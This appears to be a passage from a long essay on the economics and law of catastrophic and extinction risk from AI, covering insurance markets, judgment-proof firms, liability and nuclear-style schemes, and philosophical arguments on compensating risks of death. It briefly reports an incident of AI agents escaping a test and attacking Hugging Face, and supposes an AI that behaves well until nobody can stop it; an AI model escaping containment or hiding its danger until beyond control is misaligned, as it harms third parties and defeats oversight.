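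Companies pad such lists because shareholders find it harder to sue over a risk they were told about, so the passage is weak evidence of what Anthropic expects to happen. It is better evidence about the insurance market, which insurers describe in much the same way. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover and could afford it, but that cover on that scale does not exist. It also reports that Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers a policy that covers up to $50 million in losses from errors by AI models.

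OpenAI could reportedly get about $300 million of insurance cover in 2025, and CSIS was still using that figure in September 2026. Anthropic's settlement of a copyright case, which involved no deaths, came to $1.5 billion, and its insurance did not pay all of it, as Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

Insurers are also withdrawing AI coverage from businesses that use the technology. The Insurance Services Office, a unit of the data company Verisk, writes the standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers. In January 2026 it published optional clauses for general liability policies, the kind most firms hold. CG 40 47 excludes claims for injuries, property damage and advertising that arise from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only advertising and personal-injury claims, such as defamation by a chatbot, and leaves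 physical harm covered. By the middle of the year insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, and regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI. Verisk is considering further clauses for AI agents.

Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and some may never do so. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it will send clients elsewhere. Some cyber insurers now explicitly promise to cover AI losses, though Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. All of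 this concerns losses far smaller than those a pandemic would cause.

CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity they cannot insure is effectively forbidden. This is plausible for a hospital or a haulage firm, whose customers and lenders ask for proof of insurance, but it has not been true of the AI laboratories. Investors could read Anthropic's warning, yet they reportedly ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The company was worth about $2 trillion after its first day of trading on 19 November, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

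### When the harm is larger than the firm

Investors can ignore missing insurance partly because the law limits what they can lose. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out the consequences in "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986). A firm is judgment-proof when its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause.

Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1 percent chance of doing $10 trillion of harm, equivalent to a million deaths valued at $10 million each. If that happens, the courts can take everything the firm owns, and the victims will still recover at most a tenth of their losses. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm expects to pay only $10 billion. If the release earns $30 billion, the owners expect to gain $20 billion, while the world is on average $70 billion worse off if nobody else benefits.

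The firm also has no financial incentive to avoid additional harm beyond the point of bankruptcy. A disaster that kills 100,000 people would already bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to prefer that disaster to one that kills a million.

Shavell's main concern was the care that such a firm takes. Let x be its spending on safety, in billions of dollars, and let the chance of disaster be

p(x) = 0.01 × e^(−x/10)

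so that every $23 billion of spending divides the risk by ten. Everyone together does best when x plus the expected harm, p(x) × 10,000, is as small as possible. A firm with assets A, also in billions, cares only about x + p(x) × A. For assets between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, the spending that suits the firm is

x = 10 × ln(A / 1,000)

| Firm's assets | Spending on safety | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
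| $1 trillion | Nothing | 1 percent |
| $2 trillion | $6.9 billion | 0.5 percent |
| $5 trillion | $16.1 billion | 0.2 percent |
| $10 trillion or more | $23 billion | 0.1 percent |

These firms are strictly liable, meaning they must pay for any harm they cause, however careful they have been. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell showed that a negligence rule can make a firm careful even when it could not pay for the whole harm. If the law requires $23 billion of care, a firm that complies spends $23 billion and owes nothing more. The $2 trillion firm would still rather break the rule, since spending $6.9 billion on care and risking its assets costs it only $16.9 billion on average. Complying is cheaper for a firm with more than about $3.7 trillion in assets. But the court would have to know that $23 billion was the right amount, and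 there is no agreement yet on what careful development of a powerful AI system looks like.

Real firms have less to lose than their market value suggests. Most of Anthropic's $2 trillion market value reflects expected profits, which would disappear after a disaster. The company had $131 billion on hand before the offering, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and raised about $107 billion more. It also has nearly $900 billion of computing commitments. If it caused $10 trillion of harm and its suppliers claimed the full amount of those commitments, victims and suppliers would share about $240 billion, or roughly two cents for each dollar owed.

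Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that the law grants limited liability on the assumption that insurance or regulation will take care of the victims. In economic terms, limited liability already insures shareholders against damages that exceed the firm's assets. The victims bear those losses and receive no premium for doing so.

A firm with that free cover has little reason to buy more. Full insurance against the $10 trillion disaster would cost $100 billion at a fair price, but it would save the $1 trillion firm only $10 billion in expected damages. So even if insurers had unlimited capital, few AI companies would insure against their worst case unless the law required it.

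Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants the law to do this. In AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, he compares AI with cars. Almost every American state requires drivers to carry liability insurance, and because insurers pay the claims, they fund an institute that tests cars honestly. A similar rule would fix the incentives in the example if the insurer could tell how careful the firm was. The first dollar spent on safety would cut the expected harm, and so the premium, by $10, and the firm would keep spending up to the full $23 billion. If the insurer could not tell, careful and careless firms would pay the same premium, and the $2 trillion firm would cut its safety spending from $6.9 billion to nothing.

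### A claim that nobody could collect

A policy that paid the nurse in Accra's heirs $1 million if humanity became extinct would be worth nothing to her or to any other buyer, because nobody would be alive to collect the money or pay it. An insurer could sell the policy to everyone in the world without holding any reserves, since it would never pay a claim.

Liability insurance also leaves out the risk of extinction. An insurer that knew everything about a laboratory's models would charge the laboratory for the chance that they cause a pandemic or a long blackout, because survivors would bring claims. It would charge nothing for the chance of extinction, because it would never have to pay. Compulsory insurance could therefore work perfectly without putting a price on extinction risk.

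Even in Arrow's ideal economy, where people could buy a contract that paid out only if everyone died, nobody would want one, so its price would be zero. The nurse lacks a market in the added risk itself.

A contract about extinction can have some value if the person who expects extinction is paid up front. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not destroyed the world by 2030. Someone who expects the end can spend the money while it is still useful, but the deal is only a loan, repaid if the world survives, and no AI company pays anything under it.

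For a related reason, catastrophe bonds cannot cover extinction. Investors in these bonds receive extra interest but lose their money if a named disaster happens. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests them as one way to cover the collapse of critical infrastructure or a loss of control over AI, and they could work for disasters that leave investors alive. If only extinction triggered the loss, investors would ask for no extra interest, because they would have no use for the money they lost.

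### Charging for accidents that happen first

Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, so Weil's "Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence" (2024) suggests that courts award punitive damages for small accidents that reveal a larger, uninsurable risk. The incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face is the kind of case he has in mind. OpenAI would pay for the damage and also for the risk it took of causing something much worse.

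The one-in-a-million release used earlier costs the world $8.2 billion a year in added extinction risk. If models as dangerous as this one cause a $10 million accident every other year, a court would have to add $16.4 billion to the damages each time to make the firm pay the full cost of that risk. If such accidents happen once a century, the court would have to add $820 billion. A firm that could pay $240 billion could cover the added damages only if accidents happened at least once every 29 years or so. If they were rarer, the firm would be judgment-proof for these smaller accidents too, because the damages would exceed what it could pay.

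American courts would probably not allow awards of this size. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that punitive damages more than nine times the compensatory damages will rarely be constitutional, and $16.4 billion is 1,640 times the damage done. Trout (2024) raises the same constitutional difficulty in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* and adds that juries would be guessing at the link between the accident and the catastrophe. A company might therefore expect good lawyers to reduce its liability more reliably than good safety research would.

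Weil's proposal depends most of all on small accidents happening before a catastrophe. Carelessness with test environments may well cause both small and large accidents, in which case charging companies for the small ones would reduce both. But an AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no small accidents, and a company could get better at preventing embarrassing incidents without making its models less dangerous. Still, the proposal is one of the few that would impose liability before a catastrophe that could leave nobody to collect damages.

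### The nuclear precedent and the state as last insurer

Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American plant now buys about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident causes more damage than that, all reactor operators must contribute. Together, the insurance and contributions provide about $16 billion. Above that, the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what to do.

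Cristian Trout argues in "Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses" (2024) that AI should follow the nuclear power model. Only the developers of the most advanced systems would be strictly liable for catastrophes, and they would have to carry insurance. Trout expects the insurers to inspect, model the risks and lobby for stricter rules, as nuclear insurers have done. Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* (2025) proposes three layers: compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones.

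For AI, the inspections are probably more valuable than the money, because $16 billion is less than a five-hundredth of the $10 trillion disaster. A reactor can ruin only one region, yet Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at over 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American pool. A legal limit on liability also recreates the judgment-proof problem, because firms aren't liable for harm above the limit.

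Trout proposes that the government promise to pay for harms that no private insurer can cover, and charge developers for that promise. Governments already give AI companies much of this guarantee for free, because no government can credibly refuse to help the victims of a huge disaster. Developers would pay a risk-based fee for each training run above a certain amount of computing.

Trout would estimate the risk by polling experts, including the developers' own, with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. An answer scores higher if it is more common than the experts predicted. If 30 percent of them put a risk above one in 1,000 and the average prediction was 20 percent, each of that 30 percent scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The other 70 percent, who were predicted to be 80 percent, score about −0.13. Experts who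 believe the risk is that high tend to expect more agreement with their view than other experts do, so they can expect a better score from answering honestly if most others do too.

This method suits extinction risk because it scores answers without waiting to see whether extinction happens. But it rewards opinions that are more common among experts than expected, and experts can share a mistake. Developers would also want to understate the danger, so Trout proposes fining collusion, keeping independent experts in the majority, and ignoring each company's own answers when setting its fee.

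The design shares a weakness that Trout criticises in the nuclear scheme, which set fees by a plant's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it safely. Trout's model question for the experts is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of computing power. A careful developer and a careless one using the same amount would get the same estimate, unless the experts judged each developer separately.

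The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers could contribute to a project, and the government would raise the total to the square of the sum of the square roots of their contributions. If four companies gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, compared with only $4 million if one company gave $4 million. The formula favors research that many rivals want but none would pay for alone.

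This is insurance only for a disaster that leaves a functioning state. Washington spent about $5 trillion on Covid-19 relief, so a $10 trillion payout is imaginable, but an $82 trillion one isn't. Trout accepts that governments, too, are judgment-proof in an extinction, and says the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. It could still make developers more careful, because they would pay it before anything goes wrong, as with Tan's posted capital. But setting the fee requires the same estimate of marginal damage as any other tax on a catastrophe, and a poll may be no better a source for that estimate than a regulator.

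### A mutual insurer and rehearsed losses

AI companies could also insure one another through a mutual insurer, a company whose customers own it and share its losses. Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose one for the leading AI developers in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The insurer would also enforce standards, review incidents and pool safety research. They consider courts too slow and too poorly equipped for the job, and point out that most lawsuits are settled without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Rune Kvist co-founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI risks, and Trout works there, as Trout (2026) discloses in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, so both have a commercial interest in a larger role for insurance.

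A mutual would give each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful. At present a company gains when a rival skimps on testing and embarrasses itself. If five members had each pledged $50 billion, a disaster at one would cost the other four a total of $200 billion, so they would have a strong reason to inspect it. They would also have the expertise to understand what they found. American nuclear utilities have a mutual of this kind, which takes account of inspections by a body the industry set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident.

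The five pledges would still cover only a fortieth of a $10 trillion harm, and the risks of five companies with similar models are not independent. Members could also write standards that newcomers cannot afford to meet, which would break Heath's rule against barriers to entry. A mutual would owe nothing after an extinction, so its members would have a financial reason to prevent one only where the same precautions prevented disasters they would have to pay for.

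All these schemes need some idea of what a disaster would cost. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes estimating the cost of the most severe AI risks with a method already used for terrorism. The federal government shares large terrorism losses with insurers under a law passed after the September 2001 attacks, and it requires insurers to estimate what hypothetical attacks would cost them.

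Insurers can estimate the size of a catastrophic loss by working through a scenario. In 2015 Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge modelled a cyberattack that blacked out New York, Washington and much of the north-eastern United States. They put the cost to the economy at $243 billion, and at over $1 trillion in the most extreme version, with insurers paying less than a tenth. These estimates would not change much if AI agents carried out the attack instead of human hackers. But such exercises don't estimate the probability of a loss, which for AI is more uncertain than its size. For extinction, no such exercise is needed to estimate the size of the loss.

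### Uninsurable and external

If a farmer would bear the whole loss from a drought that no insurer will cover, his risk is uninsurable but not an externality. Conversely, a factory may throw sparks onto its neighbours' roofs without being legally liable. The neighbours can easily buy fire insurance that pays for new roofs, but the sparks are still an externality because the factory pays nothing and has no reason to fit a guard.

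The risk from AI is an externality whether or not it can be insured, because the laboratory imposes it on the nurse and doesn't pay for it. The lack of insurance removes one way to make the laboratory pay. A new insurer with $10 trillion would restore that option for pandemics, but not for extinction, if the law also made the laboratory liable and required it to buy cover.

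## Harms for which no payment is enough

No insurer can bring back the dead, however much capital it has. Many people conclude that money has no place in thinking about extinction, and that externality, an idea economists usually follow with a price, is the wrong one for it. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, describes meeting a law student who works on making AI companies internalise their externalities, meaning bear the costs they impose on others. Nottingham asked how a company could do that with a cost as large as existential risk. Doubts of this kind tend to combine three claims:

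- nobody can pay people after they have died;
- no sum of money would persuade a person to accept certain death;
- no sum of money would persuade a person to accept a small risk of death.

Nobody can compensate the dead, and hardly anybody would accept certain death for money she could never spend. But people often accept money for small risks of death, which is consistent with refusing it for certain death.

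### The price of a risk and the price of a death

Ex post compensation is paid after a harm has happened, so the dead cannot receive it. Ex ante compensation is paid for bearing a risk, before anybody knows the outcome. A laboratory could send the nurse in Accra a dollar every January for the extra one-in-a-million chance of death she faces that year, and she could spend it whatever happened later. Since the laboratory could not compensate her after her death, it has a reason to pay her beforehand.

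How much would be enough? Economists call the least a person would take to bear a harm her willingness to accept. Take again the woman with $2 million to spend over her life and a utility of 3 − 1/c, with c in millions of dollars and death counted as zero. Her utility today is 2.5. If she accepts a risk r in return for m million dollars, she is exactly as well off as before when

(1 − r) × (3 − 1/(2 + m)) = 2.5

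| Risk of death | Least she would accept | Total for 340 million people like her |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | $10 | $3.4 billion |
| 0.1 percent | $10,060 | $3.4 trillion |
| 1 percent | $106,000 | $36 trillion |
| 10 percent | $2.5 million | $850 trillion |
| 15 percent | $15 million | $5,100 trillion |
| One in six or more | No sum is enough | No sum is enough |

The price becomes infinite when the risk of death reaches one in six, because her utility can never exceed 3, however rich she gets. Even with unlimited wealth if she survives, her expected utility would be 2.5, the same as now. She would therefore refuse any sum to play Russian roulette with a six-chambered revolver, though she would accept a one-in-a-million risk for $10.

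The one-in-six limit depends on the utility formula. If each doubling of consumption added the same amount to her wellbeing, her utility would have no ceiling, and every risk short of certainty would have a price. Certain death has no price under either assumption, because 1 − r is then zero and m has no effect.

No amount of money would be enough to make a person accept a tiny risk of death only if more money couldn't make her better off or she regarded death as infinitely bad. *Valuing Life*, a textbook chapter, asks readers what they would pay to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of death, and considers someone who would devote all her present and future resources to it. Such a person would spend everything she had to remove the first small danger she met, and nobody lives like that.

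### Broome's sealed box

John Broome (1978), in *Trying to Value a Life*, argues that the price of a small risk is the wrong number to use. He starts from the compensation test, a common justification for cost-benefit analysis. The test compares the least that everyone who would lose from a project would accept for the loss with the most that everyone who would gain would pay for the gain. If the gains add up to more, the gainers can pay the losers and nobody ends up worse off. But a person whom the project will kill at once, and who can leave money to nobody, would accept no finite sum. Any project that kills one person therefore fails the test, even if it spares millions of people great suffering, and Broome thinks such a project could be right.

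In 1969, Ezra Mishan proposed a way to value deaths for which no payment is enough. Governments seldom know in advance whom a project will kill, so they can count what people would accept for the risk. Suppose a tunnel exposes 100,000 people to an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death, and each would accept $1,000. The total is $100 million, so a tunnel worth $150 million to its users passes the cost-benefit test. But about ten people will die, and if anyone could name them today, no payment would satisfy them and the tunnel would fail. *Probabilistic Value of Life vs. Deterministic Value of Time*, which also uses a tunnel example, calls this the "Broome paradox".

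Broome supports the point with several cases. In one, a computer has identified the people a project will kill, and their names are in a sealed box. The project passes as long as nobody opens the box. In another, a government plans to close the only clinic for a rare and fatal disease. It knows who has the disease but hasn't told them, so it can buy their consent cheaply. Mishan's method would also rank a project that kills a thousand unknown people above one that kills a single known person. And if people ignore a one-in-ten-million risk, a country of fifty million could kill five people at random and record no cost.

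Mishan's defence is that each person is the best judge of her own interest, so an economist has to accept the sum she names. Broome replies that she names it without knowing whether she will die. Those who will die have an interest in refusing every offer, but they don't know it. The government can't tell who they are either, but it knows that they exist and that no sum would compensate them. He concludes that the right valuation is made once the effects are settled (ex post), and that for deaths a valuation made beforehand (ex ante) is worthless.

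Economists who price risks did not accept Broome's argument. Jones-Lee (1979) replied in *Trying to value a life: Why Broome does not sweep clean*. One natural defence of pricing risks is that somebody has to decide about the tunnel before anyone knows who will die in it. If all 100,000 people would rather have the tunnel and the $1,000, refusing on their behalf overrides every one of them. Gould and Thaler find a similar conflict in health care, where a society's preferences before it knows who will fall ill can differ from its preferences afterwards, even if it always knew how many people would.

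Broome's cases are most persuasive when somebody knows who will die, or could easily find out, and profits from other people's ignorance. They are less persuasive when nobody could know. But he is right that the $1,000 doesn't compensate the ten who die. Ex ante payment can make the tunnel a gamble that everyone was willing to take, but some people will still lose. In a later lecture, *How to value a person's life*, Broome says he hates the word "statistical" in "the value of a statistical life" because it reminds him of the remark attributed to Stalin that one death is a tragedy and a million deaths are a statistic. Many other people instead dislike the word "life" in that phrase, and they seem to him to imply that saving statistical lives matters less than saving real ones.

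The infinite sum also depends on how one asks the question. Broome considers another measure, the loss of money that would leave a living person as badly off as if she were dead. For the woman in the example, this is $1.67 million, the most she would pay to escape certain death, rather than infinity. Broome denies that he is calling life infinitely valuable. If people could pay each other only in roses, he says, no number of roses would make up for any major loss, which would show only that roses are a poor measure of large losses. Money is a better measure, but it isn't good enough for life and death.

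### When everyone dies together

If each of 8.2 billion people faced a separate one-in-a-million chance of death, about 8,200 of them would almost certainly die, give or take a couple of hundred. Broome could say that these people exist and that nobody can compensate them. The laboratory's release has the same expected number of deaths, but it would kill either everyone or, in 999,999 cases out of a million, nobody. A government that approves the release doesn't know that somebody will die, so it isn't using knowledge that the victims lack, and that part of Broome's argument no longer applies. Paying everyone beforehand therefore seems less of a trick, provided the company has told people what it knows about the danger.

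Extinction makes payment harder in other ways. A mother might accept certain death for a large enough sum if it went to her children, so Broome leaves bequests out of his argument. Courts can also order a company to pay the family of a worker it has killed. The money doesn't compensate the worker, but it goes to people he may have cared about more than anything else. Extinction would kill the children and the family too, and end whatever else people had hoped would outlast them.

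Suppose the woman with $2 million also values other people's survival, at one unit of utility. She wants $10 to accept a one-in-a-million chance of dying alone, but $14 for the same chance of dying along with everyone else, because she would lose 3.5 units instead of 2.5. No sum is enough for her to accept a one-in-six chance of dying alone, and when everyone else would die too, that limit falls to one in eight. A value of life estimated from wages in dangerous jobs would miss this difference, because miners and roofers expect the rest of the world to survive them.

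### A tax that compensates nobody

A Pigouvian tax doesn't have to compensate the people harmed. If the nail factory pays the Treasury £5 a crate, it produces the efficient amount, but the neighbour still washes her sheets twice and receives nothing.

Giving her the money could even make things worse. The Dallas Fed gives the example of a railway whose trains damage a farmer's crops. The best outcome, worth $190 to the two of them, is one train a day and one planted field. If the railway must pay the farmer $60 per train for each field, the railway bears the damage, and the farmer plants two fields because he earns $160 instead of $150. The railway then pays him $120 to run a train that earns $100, and together they make only $140. If the same $60 went to the state, the farmer would bear the damage to his own crops. He would plant one field, because that would leave him $90, while two would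 leave him $40.

The reason for not paying victims, that payment would encourage them to expose themselves to more harm, is weak in the case of extinction. The nurse can't increase her exposure the way a farmer can by planting an extra field in the path of a danger, so a dollar a year would not tempt her to take on more risk. Paying her would not reduce efficiency, so the choice not to pay her is about fairness.

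A tax on an AI company for the risk only has to change what the company does, and the company pays it while everyone is alive, so the fact that the dead can't be compensated is no objection to it. Broome's objection still applies to the tax rate. A regulator has to calculate the rate from what living people would pay to avoid small risks or accept to bear them, and Broome denies that those sums measure how bad a death is.

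Economists had separated efficiency from actual payment long before Broome wrote. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the gainers *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never paid. John Hicks proposed a related test the same year, which counts a change as an improvement if the losers could not bribe the gainers to give it up. The two tests usually agree when the sums are small. Suppose, though, that a machine would earn its owner $5 million and expose the woman with $2 million to a 20 percent chance of death. The machine fails Kaldor's test because no payment would satisfy her, but it passes Hicks's test because she would pay at most $1 million to stop it.

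Broome thought that by 1978 most people accepted that a compensation test was valid only if the compensation was actually paid. A payment that someone could have made but didn't does nothing for the person harmed. Tests of possible compensation measure the size of the gains and losses, which is useful to a government that can help the losers in other ways, but no government can help people after they have died.

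### Why one may not simply pay

If the company did pay, would that entitle it to impose the risk? In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) pictures each person's rights as a boundary around her. He asks why anyone should ever be forbidden to cross it if he pays her full compensation, enough to leave her no worse off than if he had not crossed it.

One answer concerns how the gain is divided. Suppose a company would pay up to $10 a person to release its model, and the nurse would accept $1 for her share of the risk. Full compensation gives her $1 and leaves the company with $9. If the company had needed her agreement, they might have settled on any price between $1 and $10. Under a rule of "cross and compensate", whoever does the crossing therefore gets the most favourable bargain possible, and Nozick knows of no theory of fair prices that supports this.

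Nozick is more interested in fear. A man who hears that somebody collected $2,000 for a broken arm may think the arm was worth it. But if he hears that someone may break his own arm next month and pay him $2,000, he will spend the month afraid. If the law allowed assault as long as the attacker paid compensation, everyone would live with that fear, and people who were never attacked would get nothing for it. This makes assault a public wrong as well as a private one. Few people would fear losing a car for a month with full compensation, so that can remain a private matter.

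The argument from fear fits AI imperfectly. Many people have never thought about extinction, and Nozick admits that an act may have too small a chance of harming any given person to frighten her. He adds that many such acts together can frighten people even if no single one does, and that nobody in particular is then responsible for the fear. Ten laboratories, for example, could each add a risk too small to notice. Nozick's theory of rights doesn't settle the matter either, because he finds no principled line between a risk that violates somebody's rights and one that doesn't.

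He argues that a rule allowing acts only with full compensation would in effect forbid acts that cause injuries no payment can make good, since nobody could meet the condition. He then has to explain why trains and mines are acceptable, since both will kill somebody. He considers paying everyone exposed to the risk instead of only the victims. Paying only the victims' estates might have nearly the same effect, because a living person could sell the right to the payment to a company that collected such rights. But that right would be worthless after an extinction, so for extinction only a direct payment to those at risk would work.

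Nozick also discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose ordinary risks of death, since each gains the same freedom in return. Motorists, for example, endanger one another. Two AI laboratories might accept such a trade with each other, but the nurse has no model to release, so she would be giving them a freedom she can't use herself.

### Consent, damages or a prohibition

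Lawyers have more exact terms for these choices. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) begins with entitlements. When interests conflict, the law decides which side prevails, and that side holds an entitlement, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet. The law can protect an entitlement in three ways.

- Under a property rule, anybody who wants the entitlement must buy it from its holder at a price she agrees to.
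- Under a liability rule, somebody may take or destroy it without her agreement if he pays a price set by a court or another public body.
- If it is inalienable, the law forbids its sale even when both sides are willing.

The same house can fall under all three. A neighbour who wants it must persuade the owner to sell, the government may take it for a road at an official price, and a sale the owner makes while drunk is void.

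If people are entitled to be free of added extinction risk, a property rule would require the laboratory to get everyone's consent, so a single refusal would stop the release. Calabresi and Melamed recommend liability rules where such consent would cost too much to get. Drivers can't negotiate in advance with everyone they might hit, so the law lets them drive and makes them pay for accidents. For extinction, the laboratory would have to pay beforehand, at a price based on an official estimate of the danger. Estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of a thousand or more, and Calabresi and Melamed think liability rules are unsuitable for a cost that nobody can measure in an acceptably objective way. On their view, the state must then ignore the cost or forbid whatever causes it.

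They give another reason for inalienability that fits extinction closely. A landowner who sells to a polluter harms neighbours who had no part in the sale. The nurse would do the same if she sold the laboratory permission to endanger her, because the laboratory can't endanger her without endangering the woman next door. Her permission would count only if everybody else had given theirs, including children too young to give it.

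The legal scholar Robert Cooter drew a similar distinction in "Prices and Sanctions" (1984). As the magazine *Regulation* summarised it in *The Carrot and the Stick* (1985), a price is money that the law takes for doing something permitted, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. A firm that faces a price cuts back gradually as the price rises. A sanction takes effect all at once when the firm crosses a line, so the position of the line matters more than the exact size of the penalty. De Geest (2014), in *Irredeemable Acts, Rent Seeking, and the Limits of the Legal System*, explains that prices suit pollution and speeding because these are sometimes worth the harm they cause. Nobody defends robbery on those grounds. Calabresi and Melamed argue that if the law only charged a thief the value of what he took, theft would become a way to buy things from people who hadn't agreed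 to sell.

Imposing a very small risk of extinction is like speeding, while imposing a large one is like robbery. Almost any useful new technology might add a minute chance of disaster, and forbidding them all would be absurd. But no fee could make it permissible for a company to knowingly run a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

Cooter also advises officials to use sanctions when they know what conduct is right but can't measure the harm in each case, and prices when they can measure the harm but don't know how much of the activity is best. With AI, they know neither the right conduct nor the size of the harm very well. Still, a rule against releasing a model that fails a safety test spares them from putting a dollar value on the danger, and they can enforce it before a catastrophe, while there are still people to do so. The penalty has to be large enough that companies don't treat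 it as the price of breaking the rule.

### From no payment to a ban

One could argue for prohibition more directly. If no finite payment is enough to compensate for a harm, its marginal damage is infinite, so the Pigouvian price is infinite and the efficient level of the activity is zero. On this argument, extinction risk is still an externality, and the economics of externalities implies a ban on whatever causes it.

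This doesn't work for small risks. The woman with $2 million wants $10 to accept a one-in-a-million risk of death, or $14 if everyone would die with her, so the damage is finite and the efficient level may be above zero. The damage becomes infinite only if the dead must be fully compensated, and that requirement would also ban roads, railways and the tunnel. A ban on AI could also cause deaths if the technology would have cured diseases. Both allowing and banning AI would then carry an infinite loss, and comparing them would give no answer.

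For large risks the premise may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it alone. The machine earns its owner $5 million and gives the woman a 20 percent chance of death. If she has a right to be safe, he can't buy it from her at any price, so leaving the machine off is efficient. If he has a right to run it, she can offer at most $1 million for him to stop, which he will refuse, so running it is also efficient. Since both outcomes are efficient, the ban follows only if we add the moral judgement that he has no right to expose her to such a danger, which very few people would dispute.

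Broome would reject the inference too. He thinks a compensation test can show that a project should go ahead, provided that somebody pays the compensation, but not that it shouldn't. A death that money can't compensate for may still be worth accepting for something else that money can't measure. Safety can sometimes compensate for danger where money can't. If an AI model raised the nurse's yearly chance of dying by one in a million and its medical discoveries lowered it by two in a million, she would be safer with it, though the risk to everything else she cares about would remain.

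A better argument for forbidding large risks does not rely on infinities. By the table's figures, 340 million people like the woman would want a total of $850 trillion, about 27 years of American output, to accept a 10 percent risk. No company could pay that. Calabresi and Melamed point out that when a price is so high that nobody would pay it, a system for setting and collecting it is wasteful, and it is more efficient to forbid the activity. This argument does not justify forbidding ordinary traffic, because the benefits of traffic are large enough to cover what people would want for its risks.

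The argument assumes that the benefits of AI could not reach such a figure, but some economists expect them to be enormous. Handing out money wouldn't be enough, because 340 million people can't all spend an extra $2.5 million unless the AI produces the goods for them to buy. To make up for a 10 percent chance of extinction, it would have to raise the woman's lifetime consumption from $2 million to $4.5 million, or to $9 million if she also values other people's survival as before. Growth on that scale is conceivable, but it would have to reach the nurse in Accra as well as the shareholders, and there would have to be no safer way to achieve it, such as developing the same AI more slowly.

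If a government did forbid a release, the laboratory might itself ask for compensation. Calabresi and Melamed describe a rule under which neighbours may stop a polluter if they pay him for what he loses. Nozick thinks some restrictions call for such payment. For example, a person with epilepsy who is forbidden to drive may never have hurt anybody, and the people made safer by the ban should compensate him for his loss. But Nozick does not think people must compensate a man for stopping him from playing Russian roulette on them, or that a factory's neighbours must compensate its owner for stopping him from using a cheap but very dangerous process.

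## Harms to people who do not yet exist

Someone alive today could accept a payment from an AI laboratory for bearing the risk, refuse it or join a lawsuit. People born long afterwards can do none of these things, and if humanity goes extinct they will never be born. They may also outnumber people alive today many times over. An externality is an effect on others, so the size of the externality from extinction risk depends on whether future people count as others.

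### Three groups of future people

Suppose the nurse has a three-year-old son. Like her, he is a third party to the laboratory's sales. His age doesn't change that, since a factory's smoke is an externality for the neighbour's children too. He has more years to lose than his mother, but studies of wages in dangerous jobs, the usual source for estimates of the value of a life, can't measure what those years are worth to him because he has no job.

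Other victims might not have been born when the laboratory made its decision. About 130 million babies are born each year, so if a release today led to extinction ten years from now, more than a billion of the dead would be children born in between. They can be injured parties too. If a builder installs a faulty boiler in a school and it explodes ten years later and kills a pupil, he has harmed her even if she was born after he finished the job. The same seems to apply to children who grow up with broken hospitals and too little food after a catastrophe that humanity survives. If they would have existed anyway, the catastrophe has made their lives worse.

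The third group is people who will exist only if humanity survives, such as the great-grandchildren the nurse's son might have had. Extinction doesn't kill them or make them poorer, because they never live. That makes them much harder to count as injured parties.

### The non-identity problem

The group of future people who would exist with or without an AI model's release is smaller than it looks. The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that everyone grows from one particular egg and sperm. If a woman had conceived a month later, she would have had a different child. A model that changes how millions of people work also changes when they get home, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, probably nobody alive would have existed without the release.

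Parfit imagined a community that chooses a cheap energy policy over a safer one and buries its nuclear waste. Living standards rise for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people, whose lives until then were well worth living. The policy changed who met whom, so these people would never have been born under the safer one. The policy caused their deaths, yet it did not make them worse off than they would have been without it. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

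Suppose a laboratory releases a model, and this leads by the year 2200 to a world in which AI systems make every important decision and people live confined lives that are still worth living. A woman born into that world owes her existence to the release. In Buchanan and Stubblebine's formula, a person is affected if her wellbeing changes with somebody else's activity. Without the release, she would never have existed and would have had no level of wellbeing, so there is no change to measure.

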